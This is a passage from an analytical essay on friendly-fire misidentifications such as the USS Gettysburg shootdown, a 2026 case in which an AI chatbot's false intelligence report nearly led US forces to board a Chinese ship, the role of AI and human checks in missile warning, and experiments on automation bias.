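The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. Task & Purpose says only that the ship tracked it, and none of the published accounts explains why the ship held fire. The second jet's crew had made several mayday calls, and the radio plea to stop shooting had already gone out, so either might have persuaded someone not to fire. But the ship's crew might also have identified the aircraft on its own, or been unable to complete the engagement. Because the reason is unknown, this case can't be counted as a successful human check.

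False alarms are easy to overlook when the aircraft survives. The military's first announcement mentioned only the jet that the Gettysburg had destroyed. Business Insider reported that a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024, and that the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A count of friendly aircraft lost would leave out both the drone and the third aircraft, although each was mistaken for a threat.

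### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The Navy's investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited what he could do.

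In 1988 the Navy cleared Captain Rogers of the Vincennes because he had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg's investigators instead judged its captain's decision by all the information available to him, including information his team had failed to use, and Rogers would have done worse by that standard.

The newer test gives captains a reason to find out whether their equipment and crew are reliable before they need them. The investigators explicitly faulted the Gettysburg's captain because he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in both. The test is also a hard standard for someone who must decide in seconds, because investigators can usually find a correct reading somewhere on the ship after a mistake.

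They blamed others besides him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told.

The Navy's public summary is less clear about how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but not to the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, though the same article describes several. The investigation cites the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the reasons for its judgment of the captain's decision. A working IFF would probably have prevented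 the mistake, but the crew might also have avoided it if they had known the IFF was broken.

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system since the shootdown. Another said that the IFF trouble extended beyond cruisers and that the Navy had worked with contractors to fix the software. TWZ reports that the Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The officer who oversaw the investigation recommended sending it to dozens of commands so they could change their own practices.

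None of the accounts gives results from the new training or misidentification rates before and after the repairs, so it is too early to tell how well the changes work. The Navy refused to say whom it had punished. The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times notes that he had completed a normal two-year tour and that the published report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

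### Where the correct identification was

In both cases a correct identification existed before the first launch, but what kept it from the person firing was different.

Over Tehran, the military office that had cleared the flight had the information the operator needed. His only known way to get it was to call the coordination center, and by Iran's account the call failed. Even a successful call might not have been enough. Because of the misalignment, he would have described an object approaching from the southwest, and the center would have had to realize that he meant the airliner to his southeast. To catch the error, the center would have needed to compare the target's height, speed and distance, as well as its direction, with its own picture of the airspace.

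In the Red Sea, the knowledge that the aircraft were friendly was spread among the aircrews, the carrier and the admiral's staff. It could have reached the captain, since the voice radio worked well enough to carry "Stop shooting at us" and Link 16 had come back about two hours earlier, though it was still unreliable. The people who had the information either did not realize in time that he lacked it or did not insist. Gettysburg was also responsible for the group's air defense, so the others had reason to defer to it, as Carlson had deferred to the Vincennes.

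A better network would have helped both crews but would not have been enough for either. The Tor operator also needed a correct heading, or a center that could recognize a false one, and the Gettysburg's captain needed people who would interrupt him.

The rules for what to do when no reply came also differed. The Iranian operator was supposed to hold his fire until he heard from the center, and the airliner would have survived if he had obeyed. The Gettysburg's captain could fire in self-defense without permission, so he was free to shoot if nobody objected. Requiring him to wait for permission could have saved the jets, but it would also have given a real cruise missile more time to reach the ship. Telling the cruiser's crew earlier in the evening when the jets were coming back, and confirming that they had understood, would have been a precaution with less risk to the ship.

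### The losses of 2026

American forces have lost additional aircraft to friendly fire since the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. There is still too little public evidence to show what went wrong.

In March, during the first days of the war, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. Early statements attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, but later press reports attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, still gave the earlier explanation in December. The two versions may partly overlap, since fighters can belong to a country's air defenses. But a ground battery's crew would have been judging tracks on a screen, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, while a fighter pilot might have been close enough to see the aircraft. If a single pilot shot down all three, the losses may come from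 one misidentification and should not be counted as three independent errors.

On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched drones and missiles toward ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Iranian officials said that another American aircraft had hit the F-16, and two days later US Central Command gave largely the same explanation. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that this was the American military's first public explanation.

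Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An unnamed American official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, though Slayton notes that it was unclear whether they had hit it directly. The Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

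The new term could apply whether a person misread a correct machine reading or accepted a wrong one. Central Command has not said what the other aircraft's crew thought the F-16 was, whether its IFF was working, or whether anyone else in the area had identified it correctly. Its investigation was still under way on 6 December.

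## AI-assisted warnings and the case for a human check

In the spring of 2026, during the same war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

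### The report on the Chinese ship

According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated the report.

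Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the result look like ordinary intelligence work. The false warnings of June 1980 also arrived in the correct format.

Commanders treated the report as accurate. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined it more closely, found that the analyst had used AI, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

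This entire account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the intelligence about the manifest, did not respond to CNN's questions. Other news outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. According to Schuler, two of the four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, though ynet attributes this claim to all four. Only one source said that the report "almost started a war".

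That remark is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive was more cautious, predicting that a boarding would cause a significant diplomatic incident. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, wrote that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force and both countries to escalate to nuclear war.

Several important facts are not public:

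- CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is also unknown.
- The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different.
- None of the accounts gives the analyst's exact question, or says whether the chatbot's answer included its sources or any sign of doubt.
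- Nobody has explained what made officials take a second look.

People had much more time to decide than in the other cases. No timetable is public, but the analyst had time to write and circulate a report, and commanders had time to plan an operation and launch aircraft. One person accepted the AI's output, and later reviewers had time to reject it. By then the operation was already under way, and the boarding would have gone ahead if they had not stopped it.

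CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Schuler reports that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The review may therefore have succeeded more because of the particular officials involved than because of a reliable procedure.

### Did AI make the analyst more careless?

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It probably was, since the analyst passed on a wrong answer without catching the error. But even a careful check can miss an error, and nobody has said what checks this analyst made.

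Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. An officer who writes a report without AI has to find the sources, and may notice a gap while doing so.

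Keating also describes automation bias as a paradox in which automation reduces errors overall but people cause a larger share of those that remain. That share can rise even if people are as careful as before. If people and machines each cause 50 errors, and better software cuts the machines' errors to 10, the human share rises from 50% to 83%.

Two other cases suggest that human approval can become a formality. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause and that the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system, is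 still in question. Palantir, which develops Maven, has since changed the software so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, which could catch some errors but not those in the intelligence itself.

### AI in missile warning

AI can help with nuclear warning without authority to launch. It can detect possible missiles, combine data from several sensors, or summarize the result for the people who decide.

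In January 2025, Breaking Defense described nuclear command and control as off-limits to the American military's experiments with AI. But Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was already developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks in sensor data. The software uses an object's speed, shape and height to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault.

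In September 2026 the Pentagon went further. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software that could combine data on space and missile threats, as Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for a system that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports, and displays new data within five seconds. Each output should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of where the data came from.

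The software should support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process, so the military could choose how much human control to keep. But this was a request for proposals, with responses due on 24 September, not a working part of the nuclear warning system.

China's plans are harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is not seeking AI systems for nuclear decisions, but the military might not publish a request for one.

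### Would AI reduce false alarms?

AI software that looked for faulty data might have caught the false missile warnings of June 1980, but NORAD fixed that problem with simpler changes that did not need AI.

The 1983 alarm is a better case for AI. If sunlight on high clouds caused it, software trained on many examples of reflections and real launches might have told the two apart. But the alignment of sun, clouds and satellite was unusual, so the training data might have contained nothing like it.

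AI would probably have helped least in 1995. The radar correctly detected a rocket that flew much like a Trident missile, and software that judged speed, shape and height could easily have classified it as one. The officers needed to know where it was going and whether an attack made sense. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

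Training data is a more general problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A model can learn from missile tests, but AI Frontiers points out that no data exist on fighting a nuclear war. An enemy could also try to fool the software by manipulating its inputs. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, sees benefits in areas such as maintenance and planning, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) he considers some of the risks inherent in machine learning.

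Supporters also argue that faster processing would give a president more time, which Breaking Defense presents as the main attraction of a limited role for AI in a nuclear crisis. Software could compare reports faster, but part of the delay would remain because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises into view. Leaders might also use the minutes saved to launch earlier instead of checking longer. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that human control may not be enough if warning "outruns understanding".

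### Promises about launch authority

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defense act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in nuclear decisions. Chatham House proposed extending the Biden-Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having each state make its own statement if they could not agree on a joint one. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome in July 2026. The signatories were private individuals, however, and could not commit any government.

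AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control because neither would ever have considered giving it up. On this view, leaders trust their own judgment too much, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share power. If this is right, the agreement changed little in practice, but it could still make it harder for a later government to hand over the decision gradually, for example by letting software act when leaders cannot be reached.

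The promise covers who may order a launch, but not how that person learns of an attack. A president who orders a launch after reading a false AI summary would still be exercising the human control that the two countries promised to preserve. AI Frontiers also argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know they were following a machine's advice, so they had no reason to resist it.

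### The argument from Petrov

According to Keating, people who call for a "human in the loop" probably have Petrov in mind. The argument is that any warning system will sometimes fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Software that can act on its own output would then act on the error, while a person may have information that the software lacks and refuse. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, drew the same lesson in an article about AI in nuclear weapons systems (Parke, 2023). Its subtitle includes the warning that next time "nobody will stop the launch".

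Petrov's case shows that a person can recognize a false warning before a second sensor has had time to contradict it. It does not quite show a person stopping a launch, because his superiors probably would not have ordered one on satellite data alone.

Stanislav Petrov is a single example, and he is famous because he was right. A rule requiring a human decision would also have left the decision to the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter.

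### Doubting a warning without other evidence

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of what he expected a first strike to look like and what he knew about the software, neither of which came from the warning itself. An officer who receives an AI summary could still ask whether an attack with five missiles makes sense. But a neural network would be much harder to debug, because its behavior depends on a vast set of learned numbers rather than rules an engineer wrote.

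Fusing the data could also hide disagreements between sensors. In 1979, NORAD's officers could see that the radars showed nothing. Good fusion software would also have detected this and given the attack a low score. But if the software failed, officers who saw only its combined picture would have nothing to compare it with. The record of data sources that the Defense Innovation Unit wants could help if officers have time to open it, which the Patriot crew that fired on Nathan White's F/A-18 did not have.

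The arithmetic of base rates shows how much a person can add. Keep $b$ (the base rate), $h$ and $f$ (the chances of a warning with and without an attack) from the earlier formula. Let $r_1$ be the chance that a person confirms a true warning, and $r_0$ the chance that the same person confirms a false one. The odds that a confirmed warning is true are then

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{confirmed})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{confirmed})} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{h}{f}\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

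In the earlier invented example, a warning from a single channel was true about one time in a thousand. Suppose a person confirms 95% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. The ratio $r_1/r_0$ is then 19, and a confirmed warning is true about one time in fifty. But if the person confirms 95% of all warnings, true or false, the ratio is 1 and a confirmed warning is no more likely to be true than before. The person would dismiss 5% of false alarms, but also 5% of warnings of real attacks.

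A person who cannot tell true warnings from false ones may still help by delaying the decision. If an officer takes a few minutes to decide, radars may show in that time whether missiles are coming. A pause built into the software could provide the same delay, so this is an argument for waiting rather than for human judgment.

### Accurate information and bad decisions

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even a correct AI summary might not lead to a good decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they write that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything or recommending a strike. In one of their hypothetical examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement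 as a possible sign of preparations.

They are particularly concerned with "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a war with Iran that the United States could win on the ground, or end sooner by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. The nuclear strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a different group told it would kill 2 million.

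When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The larger strike apparently made the smaller one look moderate. The casualty figures were clear throughout, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information from AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give deaths their proper weight. They want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their own impulses.

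The experiment was about whether to use a nuclear weapon, not whether to believe a warning. It did not test AI, and its participants were members of the public who faced no incoming attack. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an officer would catch a false alarm, but it weakens the assumption that a person who makes the final decision will exercise restraint.

### What each side would need to show

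Supporters of AI in early warning need to show that it reduces false alarms without missing more attacks. Experience can't easily show this because false alarms and attacks are both rare. If a system runs for $n$ nights without a false alarm, we can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below $3/n$ per night. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 nights, or about 82 years, without a false alarm. Engineers can test the system much faster on recorded and simulated data, but those tests cover only faults that people have already seen or imagined.

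Supporters of a human check need to show that people who work with AI confirm true warnings much more often than false ones, and that they can do so within the few minutes available. The review that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship is evidence that people can catch an AI's mistake when they have time to examine the underlying intelligence. It is weak evidence that they could catch a false missile warning, because they may not have that time.

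Critics of the human check also lack some of the evidence they need. In the incident, one analyst and several commanders accepted a false report, but nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the military produces or how many are wrong. Because Schneider's careless officers existed before AI, critics would need to compare error rates with and without it, using analysts of similar skill and equally difficult cases.

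## Experiments on identification and launch decisions under time pressure

In a simulator or a survey, researchers can show two groups the same aircraft and vary only the order of the evidence, the source of the advice or the choices on offer. They cannot rerun a real shootdown with one thing changed. However, the experiments are less realistic because participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

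### When the same evidence arrives in a different order

Some of the most realistic experiments used Patriot officers and Army simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) gave the officers the same information about aircraft in different sequences. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how the officers identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it.

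If two pieces of evidence are unrelated, their order should make no difference. In an invented example, a hostile aircraft is four times as likely as a harmless one to leave the agreed air route, and a harmless aircraft is four times as likely as a hostile one to send a civil code. An officer who starts with even odds and sees both signs should end with even odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{harmless})} = 1 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$$

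Now suppose that the officer interprets the second sign in light of the first and gives it half its proper strength, a factor of two instead of four. If the aircraft leaves the route first, the odds are 4 × ½, or two to one that it is hostile. If the civil code comes first, the odds are ¼ × 2, or two to one that it is harmless. Psychologists call this a primacy effect because the earliest evidence counts most, and they call the opposite pattern a recency effect.

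Leonard Adelman's research found that officers sometimes keep their first impression and sometimes give the latest evidence more weight than what came before. According to *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, they keep their first impression when they can explain the latest evidence away. The Vincennes crew explained away a civil transponder code, but they would have found it harder to dismiss a turn back toward Iran.

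Experienced officers showed these effects both alone and in two-person teams, so adding a second person at the console does not reliably prevent them. Both people usually see the evidence in the same order, and the second may hear the first one's interpretation before forming a view.

Some of the officers' changes of mind may have been justified, since the order of events can itself be informative. A pilot who strays from the route and then returns may have corrected an error. An aircraft that follows the route and then leaves it near a battery is more worrying. Adelman describes the officers as reinterpreting the information, which could sometimes be reasonable. To show that the order made their judgments worse, an experimenter would need to know the right answer for each sequence.

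Officers in a simulator also know that an instructor has probably included some hostile aircraft, whereas a real crew may see only friendly traffic for weeks. This could make them more willing to identify an aircraft as hostile than they would be on an ordinary watch.

### How naval officers recognize a situation

Kaempf and colleagues, working with the US Navy, studied how experienced officers reach a judgment. They analyzed the decisions of ships' captains and tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. In 87% of the exchanges of information about what was happening, the officers matched events to situations they had met before. In 12%, they built a story, meaning a new explanation for what they saw.

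These figures fit with naturalistic decision making, an approach that studies people doing real work instead of solving laboratory puzzles. Klein's (2008) review of the field emphasizes that experience lets people categorize a situation quickly and so make effective decisions. An officer who has watched hundreds of airliners climb away from an airport can recognize another without calculating probabilities.

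The two kinds of study measured different things, so this need not contradict Adelman's finding that evidence order could sway experienced officers. Kaempf and colleagues classified how officers reached a judgment, which does not show how often they were right. A crew that wrongly matches an airliner to an expected fighter attack uses the same method as one that correctly recognizes the airliner. Adelman presented the same information in different orders, which can reveal inconsistent judgments but not how quickly or well officers handle familiar cases.

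Experience could therefore help officers judge familiar cases without protecting them from an early wrong impression. It may also give them more ways to explain away contrary evidence, because they know more exceptions. To test this, experienced and inexperienced officers would need to judge the same aircraft with the evidence presented in both orders.

People also learn best from experience when they find out whether they were right. Air-defense crews see many harmless aircraft but hardly any real attacks, so they have far more chances to learn to recognize an airliner than an attacker.

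### The Navy's research on stress, displays and training

The Office of Naval Research paid for much of this work through a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the program began in response to the Vincennes shootdown and the missed attack on USS Stark. Training crews only to wait longer might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown but would not have helped the Stark, so the program had to address both false alarms and missed attacks.

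Hutchins and Kowalski, in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, reported early results from crews in a simulated Aegis combat information center. Further tests used scenarios of peacekeeping missions in coastal waters, where warships and civilian traffic share a small area. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, concluded that existing equipment served even experienced decision makers poorly, which suggests that inexperience alone does not explain crews' mistakes.

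The researchers then designed prototype displays around the two methods Kaempf and colleagues had observed, matching and story-building. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe the goal as reducing the mismatch between how a system presents information and how people use it. On the Vincennes, for example, a graph of the aircraft's height over time would have let officers see the climb at a glance.

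A display that helps officers match patterns may not help them question a wrong match. To do that, it would have to make contrary evidence hard to ignore, for instance by listing what the current identification fails to explain. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison intended the prototype in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* for any brief, ambiguous situation, where officers would most need such a list. But reading extra information takes time, so a test has to measure missed attacks as well as false alarms.

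The program also developed training. McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive, self-paced course that taught officers the facts and procedures they needed. An officer could learn all of this and still explain away a civil code. To learn to question their own interpretation of events, officers also have to practice looking for evidence against an identification they have already made, including in cases where their first answer was right and further doubt would waste time.

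In one experiment on tactical teams, the training strategies significantly changed team performance, while the level of stress had no conclusive effect. This does not show that stress is unimportant in combat, because the researchers could make the task harder and faster but could not make the teams fear an imminent missile strike.

After seven years, the program turned to combining the displays with the training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith described plans to study the combined effect on whole teams. The combination had to be tested separately because a display that helps one officer judge an aircraft may not help that officer persuade the captain.

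### Nine thousand people and an unreliable adviser

More recent experiments have tested what people do when a machine gives them advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

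After five practice rounds, participants classified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.
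- The recommendation was right or wrong.

In some rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

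The study did not assign participants their level of AI knowledge, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Deep knowledge was also rare, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve therefore does not show that a short course on AI would make people safer, and a course that took them from no knowledge to a little might make them less safe.

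### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

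| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without time pressure | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates in the third row are more useful because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

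Both groups appear to reject correct advice equally often, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. But their figures for aversion are probably far too high. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their totals nearly match the expected number of all easier trials with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there would be about 520 such trials, and the table lists 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 reported.

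The comparison therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' trials, or roughly 260, so 229 rejections would mean that they refused correct advice nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, because they got 77% of the practice rounds right and would usually have agreed with correct advice. The study is good evidence that cadets accepted less wrong advice, but poor evidence of how much correct advice they refused.

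The public group scored 52% in practice, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so it had barely learned the task. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system described as well tested, so some of the switching may have reflected uncertainty about the aircraft more than excessive trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues found that practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

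Participants treated advice from an AI much like advice from a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment may have measured willingness to take advice in general.

The researchers' description of the adviser influenced the cadets more. They switched 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this could not make them more accurate, because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

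### Did training protect the cadets?

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study and former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias. He also said that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military. The study cannot isolate the effect of training, because the Army had selected the cadets as well as trained them. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

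The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor attitudes toward AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If attending West Point did make them less likely to follow it, the reason may be that they had practice in making decisions or took a military task more seriously.

This result seems to contradict the curve in the nine-country survey, where AI background mattered, but the studies' different designs may explain why. The West Point model used only 870 trials, all with educated young people, and tested whether errors rose or fell steadily with knowledge. It could easily have missed a pattern in which errors rise at first and then level off.

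### What the aircraft task leaves out

Participants in both surveys gave an answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot crew may see the computer's missile symbol before they have formed their own judgment. The surveys therefore probably understate how strongly a machine's classification can influence an operator.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, which would make a real system useless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The consistently accurate machine may cause fewer errors overall, but its users get less practice at catching them.

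The surveys tested only what happens when a machine gives a wrong answer, not whether people notice a danger when it gives no alert, which is the kind of automation bias that leads to missed attacks. They also did not distinguish among people who switched to a wrong answer. Some may not have looked at the aircraft again, while others may have looked, seen the conflict and trusted the AI anyway. A better display could help the first group but would do less for the second.

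The task also included nothing like a crew. On a ship or in an air-defense battery, one person may accept the machine's label and pass it to others as a human report, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

### Israeli personnel who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found the opposite tendency in decisions about targets. According to its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting and tested its effect on combat decisions in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

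These results don't show that Israeli personnel are generally more skeptical of AI than American cadets, because the tasks differed. The cadets had to identify an aircraft, and a wrong answer harmed nobody even in the scenario. In the Israeli scenarios, accepting the AI's advice could mean killing civilians. A participant might believe that the AI had found a genuine target and still refuse the strike because it would kill too many people. Counting such a refusal as aversion to AI mixes distrust of the machine with a moral judgment about the strike.

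The researchers reduced the aversion by adding features that explained the AI's recommendations. Whether this improves decisions depends on the quality of the advice. An explanation that helps people recognize good recommendations makes them more accurate, but one that merely sounds convincing leads them to accept bad recommendations too. Because both effects lower the rejection rate, experimenters also have to measure how often people accept wrong advice.

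The result is still useful evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is weaker evidence about air defense under attack, where crews may believe that rejecting the machine's warning puts their own lives at risk.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, used a virtual-reality simulation to study a president's decision on whether to launch nuclear weapons. The simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, is named after the card that carries an American president's launch codes. According to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

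The journalist Julian Borger tried it that December. In the version he describes in *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021), a siren interrupts the president in the Oval Office, and a military aide leads the way to an underground room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. Officers are highly confident that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for its land-based missile silos, and estimate that two million Americans will die.

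Borger had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left when he first looked at the clock. A general warned him that if he had not decided by the time it reached zero, the country would lose all its land-based missiles. The aide laid out three options:

| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| A limited strike on missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
| A full-scale strike on Russian nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
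| A strike that also hits the leadership and industries that support the war | 30 to 45 million |

When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, his advisers said it was impossible to know for sure. He could not concentrate on the details until he remembered that, as president, he could order someone to turn off the siren.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had chosen one of the three strikes and that very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of a later interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The later figure is preferable because Kütt spoke while the researchers were still collecting data. Riles also gives the decision time as seven minutes, so some participants may have had less time than Borger.

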